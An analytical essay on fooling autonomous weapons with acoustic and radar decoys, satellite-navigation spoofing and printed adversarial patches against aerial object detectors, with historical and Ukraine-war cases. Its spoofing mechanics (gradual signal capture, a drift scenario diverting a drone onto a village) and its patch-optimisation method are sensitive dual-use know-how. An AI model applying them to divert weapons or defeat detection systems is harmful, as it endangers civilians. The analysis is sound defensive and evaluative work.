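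The best record of a decoy against a homing weapon involves sound. German submarines first used acoustic torpedoes on a large scale in September 1943, against two Atlantic convoys. The T-5 torpedo ran straight at first, then steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers, using only its loudness and direction. It had two hydrophones (underwater microphones), one angled left and one right. When the signal was a few decibels stronger on one side, the rudder swung hard over to that side.

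The Allies already had a suitable noisemaker, which they used to set off acoustic mines. It had two parallel steel bars that banged together as it was towed and water rushed between them. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of a 1946 US Navy study, describes how escort ships began towing such noisemakers about 200 yards behind them. The later American version was about 30 decibels louder than a small escort ship at the relevant frequency, which is a thousand times the power. Sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so a source only 20 decibels louder than the ship produces an equally strong signal at the torpedo from ten times as far away.

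Attracting the torpedo to the noisemaker was easier than keeping it away from the ship afterwards. The noisemaker's pipes were too small for the torpedo to hit reliably, so it could pass over them from behind, with the ship straight ahead. If its hydrophones received almost nothing from the rear, it would then lose the noisemaker's sound and home in on the ship. The British therefore planned to tow two noisemakers about 100 yards apart, so that when the torpedo passed one, the other would still be to its side. The Americans judged that one was enough, partly because a prisoner had wrongly said that the hydrophones were along the torpedo's sides.

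The decoy's design therefore depended on a property of the sensor that the Allies could not yet measure. Engineers rebuilt the hydrophones of an earlier model from another prisoner's description and found that their response to sound from behind was 25 to 28 decibels below the maximum, which was reassuring. In June 1944 the US Navy captured a submarine carrying two T-5s. Their hydrophones' response to sound from behind was 42 decibels below the maximum, weak enough that a single noisemaker might fail.

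In October 1944 the Navy observed 20 trial runs of captured torpedoes that steered by ship noise, using noisemakers made of banging pipes as decoys. The current noisemaker protected the ship well, and an older model failed only on a run when its output was erratic. The torpedoes swung so widely from side to side that they never passed directly over the pipes. The explanation came only after the war. Ship noise turned the rudder when it was 2 or 3 decibels stronger on one side than on the other, but the sharp peaks of the banging pipes raised the required difference to more than 12 decibels at close range. This kept the torpedo turning long after it should have straightened out, so a closer imitation of a ship's propellers might have worked less well.

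Even a good towed noisemaker could not protect a ship that lay between it and the torpedo. In one trial, a torpedo fired from 11 degrees off the bow hit the ship on its way to the noisemaker, while shots from about 20 degrees missed by 100 feet or more. The noisemaker also interfered with the escort's sonar and gave submarines early warning that the escort was approaching.

The chapter counts 51 probable T-5 hits by the end of the war in Europe, 32 of them on anti-submarine ships. Seven of those ships were towing a noisemaker, three were moving slowly to keep quiet, and 22 probably had no countermeasure in use. These counts don't show how well the noisemakers protected ships, because nobody recorded how many torpedoes the Germans fired at each group, and a torpedo that chased a noisemaker until its battery ran out usually went unnoticed. Later histories put the total fired at roughly 700,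 of which about one in nine hit. An unknown share of the rest were duds. The noisemakers may also have worked by discouraging attacks, because German commanders reportedly had orders not to fire at a ship towing one unless they were almost directly behind it.

### The price of a second signature

To fool a camera, a thermal imager and a radar together, a decoy needs the right shape, warm areas in the right places, a suitable reflector and power. Its visual, thermal and radar signatures must also be consistent with one another. A plywood tank with a corner reflector ten metres away may fool a camera and a radar separately, but not a recogniser that checks whether the image and the echo come from the same spot.

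In the search model, the harm that decoys do to the weapon depends on zα, where z is the chance that the recogniser accepts a decoy and α is the number of decoys per square kilometre. With a fixed budget, the number of decoys is inversely proportional to their price, so the best decoy is the one with the highest z per dollar, even if a more expensive one has a higher z.

An added sensor can raise the cost of deception without making it impossible, as an example with invented prices and rates shows. A plywood truck costs $1,000 and fools a camera-only weapon 40 per cent of the time, while a heated, radar-reflecting decoy costs $10,000 and fools it 80 per cent of the time. The plywood truck therefore produces five times as many false attacks per dollar. If the weapon also has a thermal imager, the cold plywood fools it only 2 per cent of the time, but the heated decoy still fools it 80 per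 cent of the time. The heated decoy then produces four times as many false attacks per dollar as the plywood truck.

### What armies are using now

Russia also uses cheap decoys in the air, launching them together with armed Shahed drones. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* (November 2024) describes a factory in Tatarstan that made about 40 unarmed drones and about 10 armed Shaheds a day, with each Shahed costing an estimated $50,000. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, identifies the main decoys as the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which makes their radar echo similar enough to a Shahed's that defenders treat them as a threat.

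The Associated Press reported that decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending in late 2024, and Maurin cites press reports of 50 per cent. An anonymous source put decoys at 80 per cent of the factory's output at the time, so either the share in the air varied a good deal or the production figures are wrong. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000, compared with several hundred thousand to several million dollars for a Western interceptor missile. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, which removes much of the decoy's price advantage.

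A Ukrainian air force spokesman told Associated Press that each drone appears on radar as a point with a speed, a direction and an altitude. A decoy that flies like a Shahed and returns a similar echo matches it on all three. Even a clear view would not always show whether a drone is armed, because the difference is inside. One Ukrainian gunner learned that a drone held only rags and foam after he had shot it down. But these decoys deceive air defences, in which people and radars select targets, so they don't show how a recogniser on board an attack drone would respond to a dummy on the ground.

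Ukraine's dummy Patriot launchers and radars are closer to that situation, but the people they are known to have deceived so far were watching video. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defence officers writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argue for "medium fidelity" decoys made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. Soldiers stay nearby to move the pieces as a real crew would. Real Patriot crews transmit as little as possible, so a silent dummy is more believable. A decoy that analysts later expose has still succeeded if the real launcher has moved in the meantime.

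Their main evidence is that Russia had claimed at least five destroyed Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries. Decoys would explain the surplus, but so would exaggeration or counting one launcher as a whole system.

Alexander and Burlison also think that weapons with automatic recognition strengthen the case for medium-fidelity decoys. They may be right, but part of their reasoning doesn't apply to these weapons. They say a rough decoy is enough because jamming and the threat from air defences leave Russian crews with low-resolution video. An onboard recogniser gets its picture straight from the camera, with no radio link to degrade it. If the software then shrinks the picture to 640 pixels, the decoy builder regains some of the advantage of low resolution, though not in the last few hundred metres.

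Mannequins are even cheaper. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that Russian forces were placing them in trenches and that AI systems could mistake them for soldiers, though the report gives this only as a possibility. A dressed mannequin has a human outline but no body heat, so it should fool a daylight camera more easily than a thermal imager. It also stays still, which would reveal it as a decoy to software that checks for movement but might not matter to a network that examines one frame at a time.

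Maurin acknowledges the same gap in the evidence, calling the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He does so despite having a commercial reason to believe in decoys, since his company, Fog Defence, develops ones that reproduce military signatures. The deception he witnessed worked on people. In January 2025, from a command post in Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench that either side might have held. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out to search the trench, which revealed that Russians held the position.

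He hypothesises that a decoy will either create a false picture or, at worst, use up analysts' attention or computing capacity before they reject it. The second effect is doubtful for a drone such as the V2U, if it does run YOLOv5, because that network does the same amount of work on every frame, whether the field below is empty or full of dummies. A decoy that it rejects would use almost none of the drone's resources, unless the drone has to fly closer to classify it.

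## Can false satellite signals lead a weapon to the wrong target?

Many long-range drones and missiles work out their position using signals from navigation satellites, such as the American GPS or the Russian GLONASS. Spoofing sends false signals that the weapon's receiver accepts as real, while jamming only drowns out the real ones. Unlike decoys, which change what a weapon's sensors pick up, spoofing changes the position the weapon computes for itself. The weapon can then end up over the wrong area even if its recogniser is working perfectly.

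### From travel times to a false position

Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which the signal left. The receiver subtracts that time from the arrival time and multiplies by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, by an unknown amount b, so the measured distance to satellite i is

ρᵢ = |r − sᵢ| + c·b

where sᵢ is the satellite's position and r is the receiver's. The three coordinates of r and the clock error b make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of one microsecond in a travel time changes the distance by 300 metres.

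The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very weak when they arrive. Civil GPS signals follow a published format, and *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that they carry no encryption or authentication. Anyone with the right transmitter can therefore produce stronger copies. One antenna can imitate all the satellites at once, because an ordinary receiver measures when signals arrive but not which direction they come from.

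The equation also shows that every receiver within range of such an antenna will compute the same position, wherever the receiver is. The trip from the antenna to the receiver delays all the false signals equally, and the receiver treats an equal delay as an error in its clock. For example, if a spoofer imitates the satellite signals that would arrive at a point in Peru, every phone, car and drone that uses the false signals will compute that point as its position.

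Moving one particular weapon by a small amount is harder. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how the team's spoofer at the University of Texas took control of a receiver. The spoofer received the real signals and transmitted copies that lined up with them to within a few metres at the target's antenna, at first too weak to have any effect. It then raised the power until the copies were slightly stronger than the originals and the receiver began to follow them. By changing the timing of each copy, the spoofer could slowly pull the computed position away from the true one. The team considered a receiver fully captured once the copies had shifted by 2 microseconds, equivalent to 600 metres, or were ten times as powerful as the originals.

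A receiver captured by false signals keeps reporting a position as normal, while a jammed receiver reports none. When a receiver is jammed, the navigation system can therefore switch to another method, and designers can decide in advance whether the weapon should continue or abort.

*Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) calls the gradual method targeted spoofing. It is the least common form, because the attacker has to track the victim precisely and adjust the signals to its motion in real time. Broadcast spoofing sends the same false signals to every receiver in a wide area. It usually makes a receiver's calculated position jump, which basic checks detect easily, but many receivers in use don't have those checks.

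### A perfect recogniser over the wrong village

An unsupervised weapon uses its position to decide when to start searching, where it must not attack and which stored terrain images to compare with the ground. It combines its position with the camera's viewing angle to locate a detected object. An error in the weapon's position shifts all of these together.

Suppose a drone flies north at 40 metres per second toward an army depot. It may attack trucks inside a square 2 kilometres wide, centred on the depot. A village lies 3 kilometres west of the depot, inside a no-strike zone. Ten minutes before the drone arrives, a spoofer captures its receiver and adds a false eastward drift of 5 metres per second. The autopilot corrects for the drift by flying west:

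5 m/s × 600 s = 3,000 m

The drone is over the village when its computed position is over the depot. Its software starts the search and finds a delivery truck with a confidence score of 0.87. The truck's computed coordinates are inside the permitted square. The no-strike zone that should have protected the village is also displaced, and covers fields another 3 kilometres to the west. Raising the confidence threshold would not help, because the recogniser has correctly identified a truck.

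The false drift is hard to distinguish from a crosswind. To hold its course in a real wind of 5 metres per second, the drone would turn its nose by about 7 degrees, an unremarkable angle. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys similarly note that an attacker can disguise a ship's false motion as a slowly changing ocean current.

A smaller search area protects a weapon from decoys, but it makes a position error more serious. In this example, a 3-kilometre shift leaves no overlap between the true and false squares. A square of 50 square kilometres, the area used in the earlier search calculations, would still cover 58 per cent of its intended ground.

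The attack is difficult because the spoofer has to follow one drone for 24 kilometres. A defender who could do that would presumably send the drone into an empty field. Someone using cruder spoofing might push the drone off course without controlling where it goes, causing it to hit the village by accident.

### A small helicopter, a yacht and a captured spy drone

The Texas team tested its spoofer on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was a Hornet Mini, an unmodified civilian helicopter drone about five feet long, hovering at about 60 feet. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the spoofer captured the drone's GPS receiver and fed it a false velocity. When the false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, the autopilot made it descend. The Hornet ignored GPS height and measured its altitude with an altimeter, but its navigation software still used GPS vertical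 speed to predict the altitude, which allowed the spoofing to work.

Shepard and colleagues report short-term control of the drone in three dimensions but don't claim that they could have flown it to a chosen place. A safety pilot stood by to stop it drifting out of control, and the team needed to know its true position to within metres. They judged it easy to make a drone crash but not to control it finely. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, a later analysis, found that a spoofer could potentially take a captured drone far from its flight plan without raising an alarm.

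The team ran the tests partly because Iran had displayed an almost intact RQ-170, an American spy drone, in December 2011. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's link to make it fly home automatically, then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran. Soon afterwards, Goyer noted in Flying magazine that Iran had not officially acknowledged this method. Shepard and colleagues call the account highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. The account could be true if Iran jammed those signals and the drone then switched to civil ones, but there is no public evidence that it was built to do so. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) still repeats the story as fact, citing a web list of famous spoofing events.

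In 2013 the Texas researchers spoofed a yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, about 30 miles off Italy. UT Austin reports that a briefcase-sized transmitter gradually took control of the ship's navigation without triggering an alarm. As in the drone test, the target's owners cooperated and the spoofer was close by, this time aboard the yacht. The two experiments show that the gradual method works on real vehicles with ordinary receivers, but not how often it would work on a hostile weapon many kilometres away.

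### Missiles that miss and drones that stray

Ukraine's Lima system is the largest reported use of spoofing against weapons. Its antennas have protected Kyiv since 2024, and when they are on, phones in the city often show their location as Lima, Peru. According to Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026), the manufacturer, Cascade Systems, says Lima diverted 30 cruise missiles and 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026. International media have not independently verified these figures.

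The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* has the most detailed claims. The commander of the unit that operates Lima says that only one of 59 Kinzhal missiles got through, and Maksym Skoretsky, the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, confirms 58 successes in 59 uses. The commander also says that Iskander ballistic missiles used to land within 10 metres of their targets but recently missed by between 100 metres and more than a kilometre. He does not say how many strikes he is comparing.

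These sources build, operate or command the system, and none has published records that would let readers separate its effect from missile faults or other defences. The phones in Kyiv are good independent evidence that ordinary receivers accept Lima's signals, but weaker evidence about missiles, which have antennas designed to reject false signals.

Even if the figures are right, they mostly show weapons missing their targets. Lima combines jamming and spoofing with another signal that, the commander says, loads wrong satellite data into the receiver so that it still doesn't work properly after leaving the area. A false position that suddenly jumps to Peru would be a poor way to guide a missile to a chosen building, but protecting a power station doesn't require that much control. In Lucorg's *Ukraine’s latest defense against Russian missiles*, a repost of a Politico article, Skoretsky says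 a 20-metre miss by a glide bomb can be enough to save its target. He also warns that a diverted weapon lands intact and does more damage where it falls than the debris of one shot down.

On 25 March 2026 a stray Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port under attack that night. ERR News' *EDF commander* quotes Estonia's military chief as saying that Russian electronic warfare had "likely been effective to some extent". On 7 May two more stray drones flew 40 kilometres into Latvia and struck a fuel depot, damaging four empty tanks. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately diverted them. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, describes this statement as the strongest public confirmation yet of the tactic.

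That statement is not independent, because it comes from Ukraine, whose drones had hit a friendly neighbour. Jamming could also have made the drones stray by leaving them to navigate with sensors that drift. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that relatively few of the hundreds of drones Ukraine has launched toward north-western Russia have strayed into neighbouring countries. A target-recognition system might pick out a fuel depot after a navigation error, but the reports do not say that these drones carried such a system.

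The evidence from the Middle East is even thinner for weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Gulf states are directing interference toward their own shores to ward off Iran's satellite-guided Shahed drones, while the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* describes this only as a possibility. Neither source gives a figure for drones diverted.

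Researchers have measured spoofing on a large scale by its effect on the positions that ships compute and broadcast. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for groups of ships that appeared to cross land, exceed 60 knots or jump more than 5 kilometres from their predicted positions. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

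That method finds crude spoofing but would usually miss gradual spoofing. A false drift of 5 metres per second adds at most 10 knots to a ship's apparent speed, which leaves an ordinary cargo ship far below the 60-knot limit. The study shows that spoofing is common in some regions, but it can't be used to estimate how rare the village scenario is.

### Making false signals harder to accept

Military signals use secret codes, so an enemy can't generate them from scratch. But the enemy can still jam them, and a weapon that then switches to civil signals loses this protection. Every receiver also needs secret keys, which is awkward for a cheap drone that may land intact in enemy territory.

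Anyone can still receive an authenticated signal, but it carries a digital signature that only the satellite operator can produce. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues said that the proposals for civil GPS allowed up to five minutes between checks of each satellite, enough time for the drift in the village example to cover 1.5 kilometres. Clements and colleagues say that authentication was still being developed and introduced in 2025, and that many older receivers can't use the newer defences.

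An antenna array can measure the direction a signal comes from. A wave arriving at angle θ reaches two elements a distance d apart with a phase difference of 2πd·sin(θ)/λ, where λ is the wavelength, about 19 centimetres for the main GPS signal. If the signals from all the supposed satellites come from one direction, they are false. The array can also combine its elements so that signals from that direction cancel out. With N elements it can normally cancel signals from N − 1 directions, so the weapon needs a larger and more expensive antenna for each additional transmitter.

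Russia has followed this path. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian units at first had to use more transmitters than the antenna had elements, and that Chinese developers then sold Russia mathematical models that overcame this tactic. Lima's operators say they responded by hiding the direction of their signals, and that 32 stations are now enough to defeat a Kinzhal's antenna.

Weapons can also compare satellite positions with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. Adding up the accelerations gives the velocity, and adding up the velocities gives the position. A constant acceleration error of size a grows into a position error of ½at²:

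| Source of error | After 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good accelerometer, 0.001 m/s² | 2 m | 45 m | 180 m |
| Cheap accelerometer, 0.01 m/s² | 18 m | 450 m | 1.8 km |
| Tilt estimate wrong by 0.1 degrees | 31 m | 770 m | 3.1 km |

The tilt matters because the software counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration. All the errors in the table are smaller than the drift in the village example, which is 300 metres after one minute and 1.5 kilometres after five. Even cheap sensors could therefore expose the drift, provided they started from a correct position and the software did not use GPS to correct their estimate. Many systems, including the Hornet's, make this correction continuously, so a false signal can corrupt the inertial estimate too. A spoofer can also start with a very slow drift and increase it gradually, keeping it within the expected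 sensor error.

Ground-based radio is another possible cross-check. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) says Russia's Chayka stations still cover Ukraine with signals much stronger than those from satellites, although some advanced Russian weapons apparently do not use them. RNTF campaigns for such backups, so it has an interest in the argument.

### Matching the ground to stored images

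A drone can find its position without radio by comparing the ground with a map in its memory. In *GNSS-denied geolocalization of UAVs by visual matching of onboard camera images*, Kinnari, Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) describe software that starts with many candidate positions and moves each one according to the drone's inertial measurements. The software converts the camera image into a view from directly above and compares it with the map at each candidate. It keeps the candidates that match well, and after enough frames these gather around the true position. The method works with a camera pointing in any direction, which saves the cost and weight of a separate downward-facing one, but it assumes that the ground nearby is roughly flat.

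CSIS reports that the V2U has a laser altimeter and follows terrain at low altitude without GPS, and the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia carried stored terrain images. Spoofing does not directly affect a weapon that navigates only by terrain. But many weapons combine methods, and the Kyiv Independent reports that Russian weapons able to navigate visually still default to satellites when a signal is available.

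In a combined system, false satellite signals can also spoil the image matching. To save computing time, the software may search only the part of the map within 500 metres of the position given by the satellite signals. If that position is 3 kilometres wrong, the search will miss the correct part of the map. The software will then accept the best of the wrong matches unless it rejects them all as too poor.

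The ground can also cause errors. *Deep UAV Localization with Reference View Rendering* (2020) names seasonal and environmental change as a central difficulty, since a summer map may not resemble the same fields under snow. In war, craters, burnt buildings and smoke also change the view. Large fields and open water have few distinctive features, and flat steppe gives a laser altimeter little to match. Between good matches, a drone can estimate its movement from successive camera frames, but *UAV Localization Using Autoencoded Satellite Images* (2021) notes that this estimate drifts without correction.

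An enemy could cover a landmark or build a false one, but leading the drone to a chosen wrong place would take far more work, because the false scenery would have to match the map frame after frame. From 200 metres up, a camera with a 40-degree field of view covers a strip about 150 metres wide. It is much easier to make the drone lose its way, for instance with smoke, which would also block the view of a recogniser that uses the same camera.

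### What an operator would see

An operator would notice at once if false signals made the map show a drone on the wrong continent. A gradual shift is much harder to notice, because one stretch of farmland looks like another and the map would show the drone exactly on its route. To detect it, the operator would have to compare the drone's video with a known landmark, such as a bridge or road junction.

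Evidence from sea is mixed on whether crews notice spoofing. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* says that the crew of a yacht used in a spoofing test knew about the test and still could not detect the changes in course. iTnews' *Students hijack luxury yacht with GPS spoofing* says that people aboard could feel the turn and see a curve in the wake while the chart showed a straight line. The two accounts may describe different manoeuvres. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea with a crew aboard, an accident widely attributed to spoofing. For aircraft, *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) calls the lack of research on human responses a significant gap.

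In the village example, an operator could prevent the attack without discovering that the position was false, because the video would show a delivery truck among houses where there should have been an army depot. But an operator asked only to confirm that the object was a truck would correctly say yes. If the false signals shifted the weapon from one stretch of country road to another, the video might show nothing suspicious.

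## Can a printed pattern hide a vehicle from a neural network?

A printed pattern can lower a network's score for a car, and in one outdoor experiment it hid real cars from a detector 40 to 60 metres above them. The effect is much weaker in better-controlled tests.

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a neural network miss or misname an object. A bright swirl of colour on a car roof can be obvious to a person and still lower the network's score for the car, so the patch doesn't have to blend in. A patch protects the object it is on, whereas decoys and false navigation signals lead a weapon to the wrong target.

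An operator who only confirms attacks is little help against a pattern that hides a vehicle from the software. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, describe drone surveillance in which software searches the footage and an operator accepts or rejects its detections. If the software misses a vehicle, the operator never gets to judge it. To catch the error, the operator would have to watch the whole video.

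### How a computer designs the pattern

A program designs the patch by adjusting the image while the network stays fixed, the reverse of training. It starts with random colours, pastes the patch onto vehicles in hundreds of photographs and runs the detector on them. For every pixel of the patch, it calculates whether a little more red, green or blue would raise or lower the detector's score for the vehicle. It then shifts each colour slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process. Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours per patch on one consumer graphics card.

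Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had their program make this quantity as small as possible across the training pictures:

L(P) = max(S) + δ·NPS(P) + γ·TV(P)

P is the patch, and S is the set of object scores for all the candidate boxes in a picture that contains the patch. An object score is an estimate of whether a box contains any object. Each class score is multiplied by the object score, so pushing the object score toward zero hides the vehicle whatever its class. The program lowers the highest object score in the picture because one high-scoring box is enough for a detection.

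NPS is the non-printability score. For each pixel it measures the distance to the nearest colour that a printer can produce, and it adds these distances up. TV, or total variation, penalises fine detail:

TV(P) = Σ √[(p − right neighbour)² + (p − lower neighbour)²]

A pixel with brightness 0.8 whose neighbours have 0.5 and 0.4 adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 to the sum, while a pixel in a uniform area adds nothing. The weights δ and γ control how strongly each penalty counts. Du and colleagues set them to 0.01 and 2.5.

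Some smoothing makes the patch more effective, even in purely digital tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied γ, which controls the smoothing, for a pattern on strips around a car. The pattern cut the object score by 33 per cent when γ was 0 and by 81 per cent when it was 1. When γ was 40, the pattern was almost a single colour and cut the score by only 47 per cent.

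The pattern also has to work when the view changes. Before each run of the detector, Du and colleagues' program randomly changed the patch's size, brightness and contrast, rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, and added noise. Averaging over such changes is called expectation over transformation, and it keeps the program from finding a pattern that works in only one photograph.

Every added condition also narrows the choice of patterns. Du and colleagues added simulated snow, rain and fog, and the resulting patches were weaker even in pictures with simulated weather. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this effect on a network that labels every pixel of an image. A patch fitted to a single picture made the network lose 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A patch that had to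 work across 855 training views made it lose 6.5 per cent, and a printable version 3 per cent. A vehicle on a road needs a patch that works from many views, so strong results on single pictures are weak evidence that a patch would hide it.

### What the designer has to know

Calculating the pattern requires the network's internal numbers. An attack designed with full knowledge of the recogniser is called a white-box attack. Du and colleagues consider this knowledge realistic if the detector comes from open-source software or the attacker can take a copy apart. Both may apply in Ukraine, where the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5 and experts read the unencrypted module from a Molniya. A white-box attack on the V2U would still require a captured copy, because retraining YOLOv5 on military images changes the public version's internal numbers.

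A black-box attack is designed without access to the recogniser's inner workings. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the attacker can observe only the final detections. Someone who had captured a working computer but couldn't read its contents could show it thousands of patterns and keep the ones that lower the detection score, but nobody can do that with a drone in flight.

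A designer who lacks even a captured computer can compute the pattern on a substitute network and rely on transfer, where a pattern designed against one network also works on another. Transfer sometimes succeeds because networks trained on similar pictures often depend on similar features, but the designer can't be sure it will work before the weapon arrives.

### Parked aircraft, a side street and a desert

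Adhikari and colleagues, a Dutch team that included the defence ministry, pasted patches onto parked aircraft in satellite and aerial photographs but did not print any of them. They measured average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most of the real objects and raises few false alarms. A patch one-tenth as wide and one-tenth as high as the box around the plane reduced average precision to 37.8 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent for random noise of the same size. When the larger of their patches lay next to the plane, average precision was 83.3 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent for noise.

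Du and colleagues put printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone at 60 metres. In the street, the patches reduced the detector's average object score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value, including when the cars were moving. In the car park, the result ranged from 21 per cent for a blue car to 75 per cent for a white one. If both cars normally scored 0.9, the blue car would drop to about 0.19, below a threshold of 0.5, but the white car would drop only to about 0.67 and the detector would still find it.

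This is the strongest outdoor evidence that patches work, but the conditions favoured the attacker. It was a white-box attack, and the team tuned each patch on photographs of the same street or car park where they tested it. They also did not film cars with a printed random pattern for comparison. In their digital tests, random patterns lowered the scores by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, so some of the outdoor effect probably came from covering the roof.

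Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported the next outdoor test in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep around a desert property in California. Most of the footage came from 400 feet, about 120 metres. They fixed patches 4 feet square to the Jeep and laid others beside its route. The patches were meant to fill the picture with false detections and suppress the real ones nearby, so they could have served as cheap decoys as well as camouflage. The team could not find one frame in 22 video sequences in which a patch worked.

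The digital versions had worked well. The best of the four detectors was trained on low-flying drone pictures of a military Humvee. The small patch cut its average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, while a random patch left it at 0.71. Printed patches also produced false detections when the team photographed them close up with a phone.

Scale is the likely explanation. The team computed one patch for satellite images in which each pixel covered 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide would have measured 48 metres on the ground. The printed one measured 1.2 metres. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its intended size removed its effect. All but one of the patches were also designed without random changes of size, but the one designed with them did no better.

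The desert result is therefore consistent with the street result. Du and colleagues matched the patch to its real size in the picture and filmed from at most half the height that Hartnett and colleagues did. Hartnett and colleagues show the effect of getting the patch's scale wrong, a mistake an army can easily make when it doesn't know how high the next drone will fly.

### An ordinary sheet on the roof

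Anything placed on a vehicle's roof hides part of the vehicle, so even an ordinary tarpaulin or cargo sign may cover the edges and windows that a network relies on. To measure what a computed pattern adds, an experimenter has to repeat the test with a size-matched control, which is an ordinary pattern of the same size in the same place, and subtract its effect.

In digital tests, Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3 in a white-box setting, with patches either on the roof or on three strips around the car.

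| Pattern | Average cut in object score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 56% |
| Computed, on roof | 73% | 6% |
| Random, on roof | 29% | 20% |
| Computed, strips around car | 86% | 7% |
| Random, strips around car | 21% | 27% |

The computed strips cut the object score by 85.51 per cent, the largest reduction in the study. Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns, not covering alone, caused most of the drop in detection. Their object scores support this, but their average precision results do not. The computed roof patch lowered average precision by 50 percentage points, and a random patch lowered it by 36, or 72 per cent as much. Random strips lowered it 59 per cent as much as the computed strips did.

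Outdoors the order reversed, and roof patches did better than strips. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. Strips also stay behind when the car drives away. The outdoor results come from Du and colleagues' experiment rather than a second one. All eleven outdoor figures and both totals of video frames match theirs, and the table's caption cites them.

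Shrestha and colleagues built their study around comparing a 2-metre-square decal altered by a program with a control, the same design before alteration. They rendered ten vehicles in a simulated city, designed the decals on seven of them and tested on the other three, in 2,534 views. They tested eleven networks, four of which were box-drawing detectors like YOLOv5. They ran one network with three different text prompts, which made thirteen test conditions in total.

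These are the shares of vehicles that each detector found without a decal and lost with one:

| Detector | Lost with computed decal | Lost with ordinary decal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (white-box) | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 points |
| FCOS | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.9 points |
| YOLOv8n | 6.3% | 3.7% | 2.6 points |

No detector lost more than 2.6 percentage points beyond the loss caused by the control. When the program could use only colours the team had measured from their own printer, the differences were even smaller. With those colours, the ordinary decal accounted for about nine-tenths of the pattern's apparent success against FCOS.

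The earlier search model can be used to estimate roughly how much such a decal would protect a vehicle. In that model, a weapon that recognises the real target 90 per cent of the time and accepts one false target in ten had a 71 per cent chance of attacking the real target when there were five false ones. If the YOLOv8n figures applied to a whole pass over the vehicle, the ordinary decal would lower that chance to 68 per cent and the computed one to 66 per cent. Adding five more decoys instead would lower it to 57 per cent and require no knowledge of the network.

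The pixel-labelling networks were more vulnerable. The share of vehicles that DeepLabv3 lost was 60 percentage points higher with the computed decal than with the control, but it had found only 27 per cent of the vehicles to begin with. For the other five pixel-labelling networks, the difference ranged from 2 to 18 points. An added object can also help a network. A grey square on the plain roof of a box truck improved one network's outline of the vehicle in 96 per cent of cases.

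Shrestha and colleagues also required their decals to look broadly like cargo markings. In a test with a smaller patch, their full set of constraints cut the patch's success rate against one pixel-labelling network from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent. An army willing to put a conspicuous pattern on a vehicle's roof could drop some of those constraints, so 2.6 points is not an upper limit for all patches.

For the physical test, they printed decals for two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without one, at distances that made the toys look as large as real vehicles do from the air. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated range of altitudes, the detector found the vehicle every time. The decals' true success rate at hiding a vehicle is therefore probably below 13.3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.133)²¹, or about 5 per cent.

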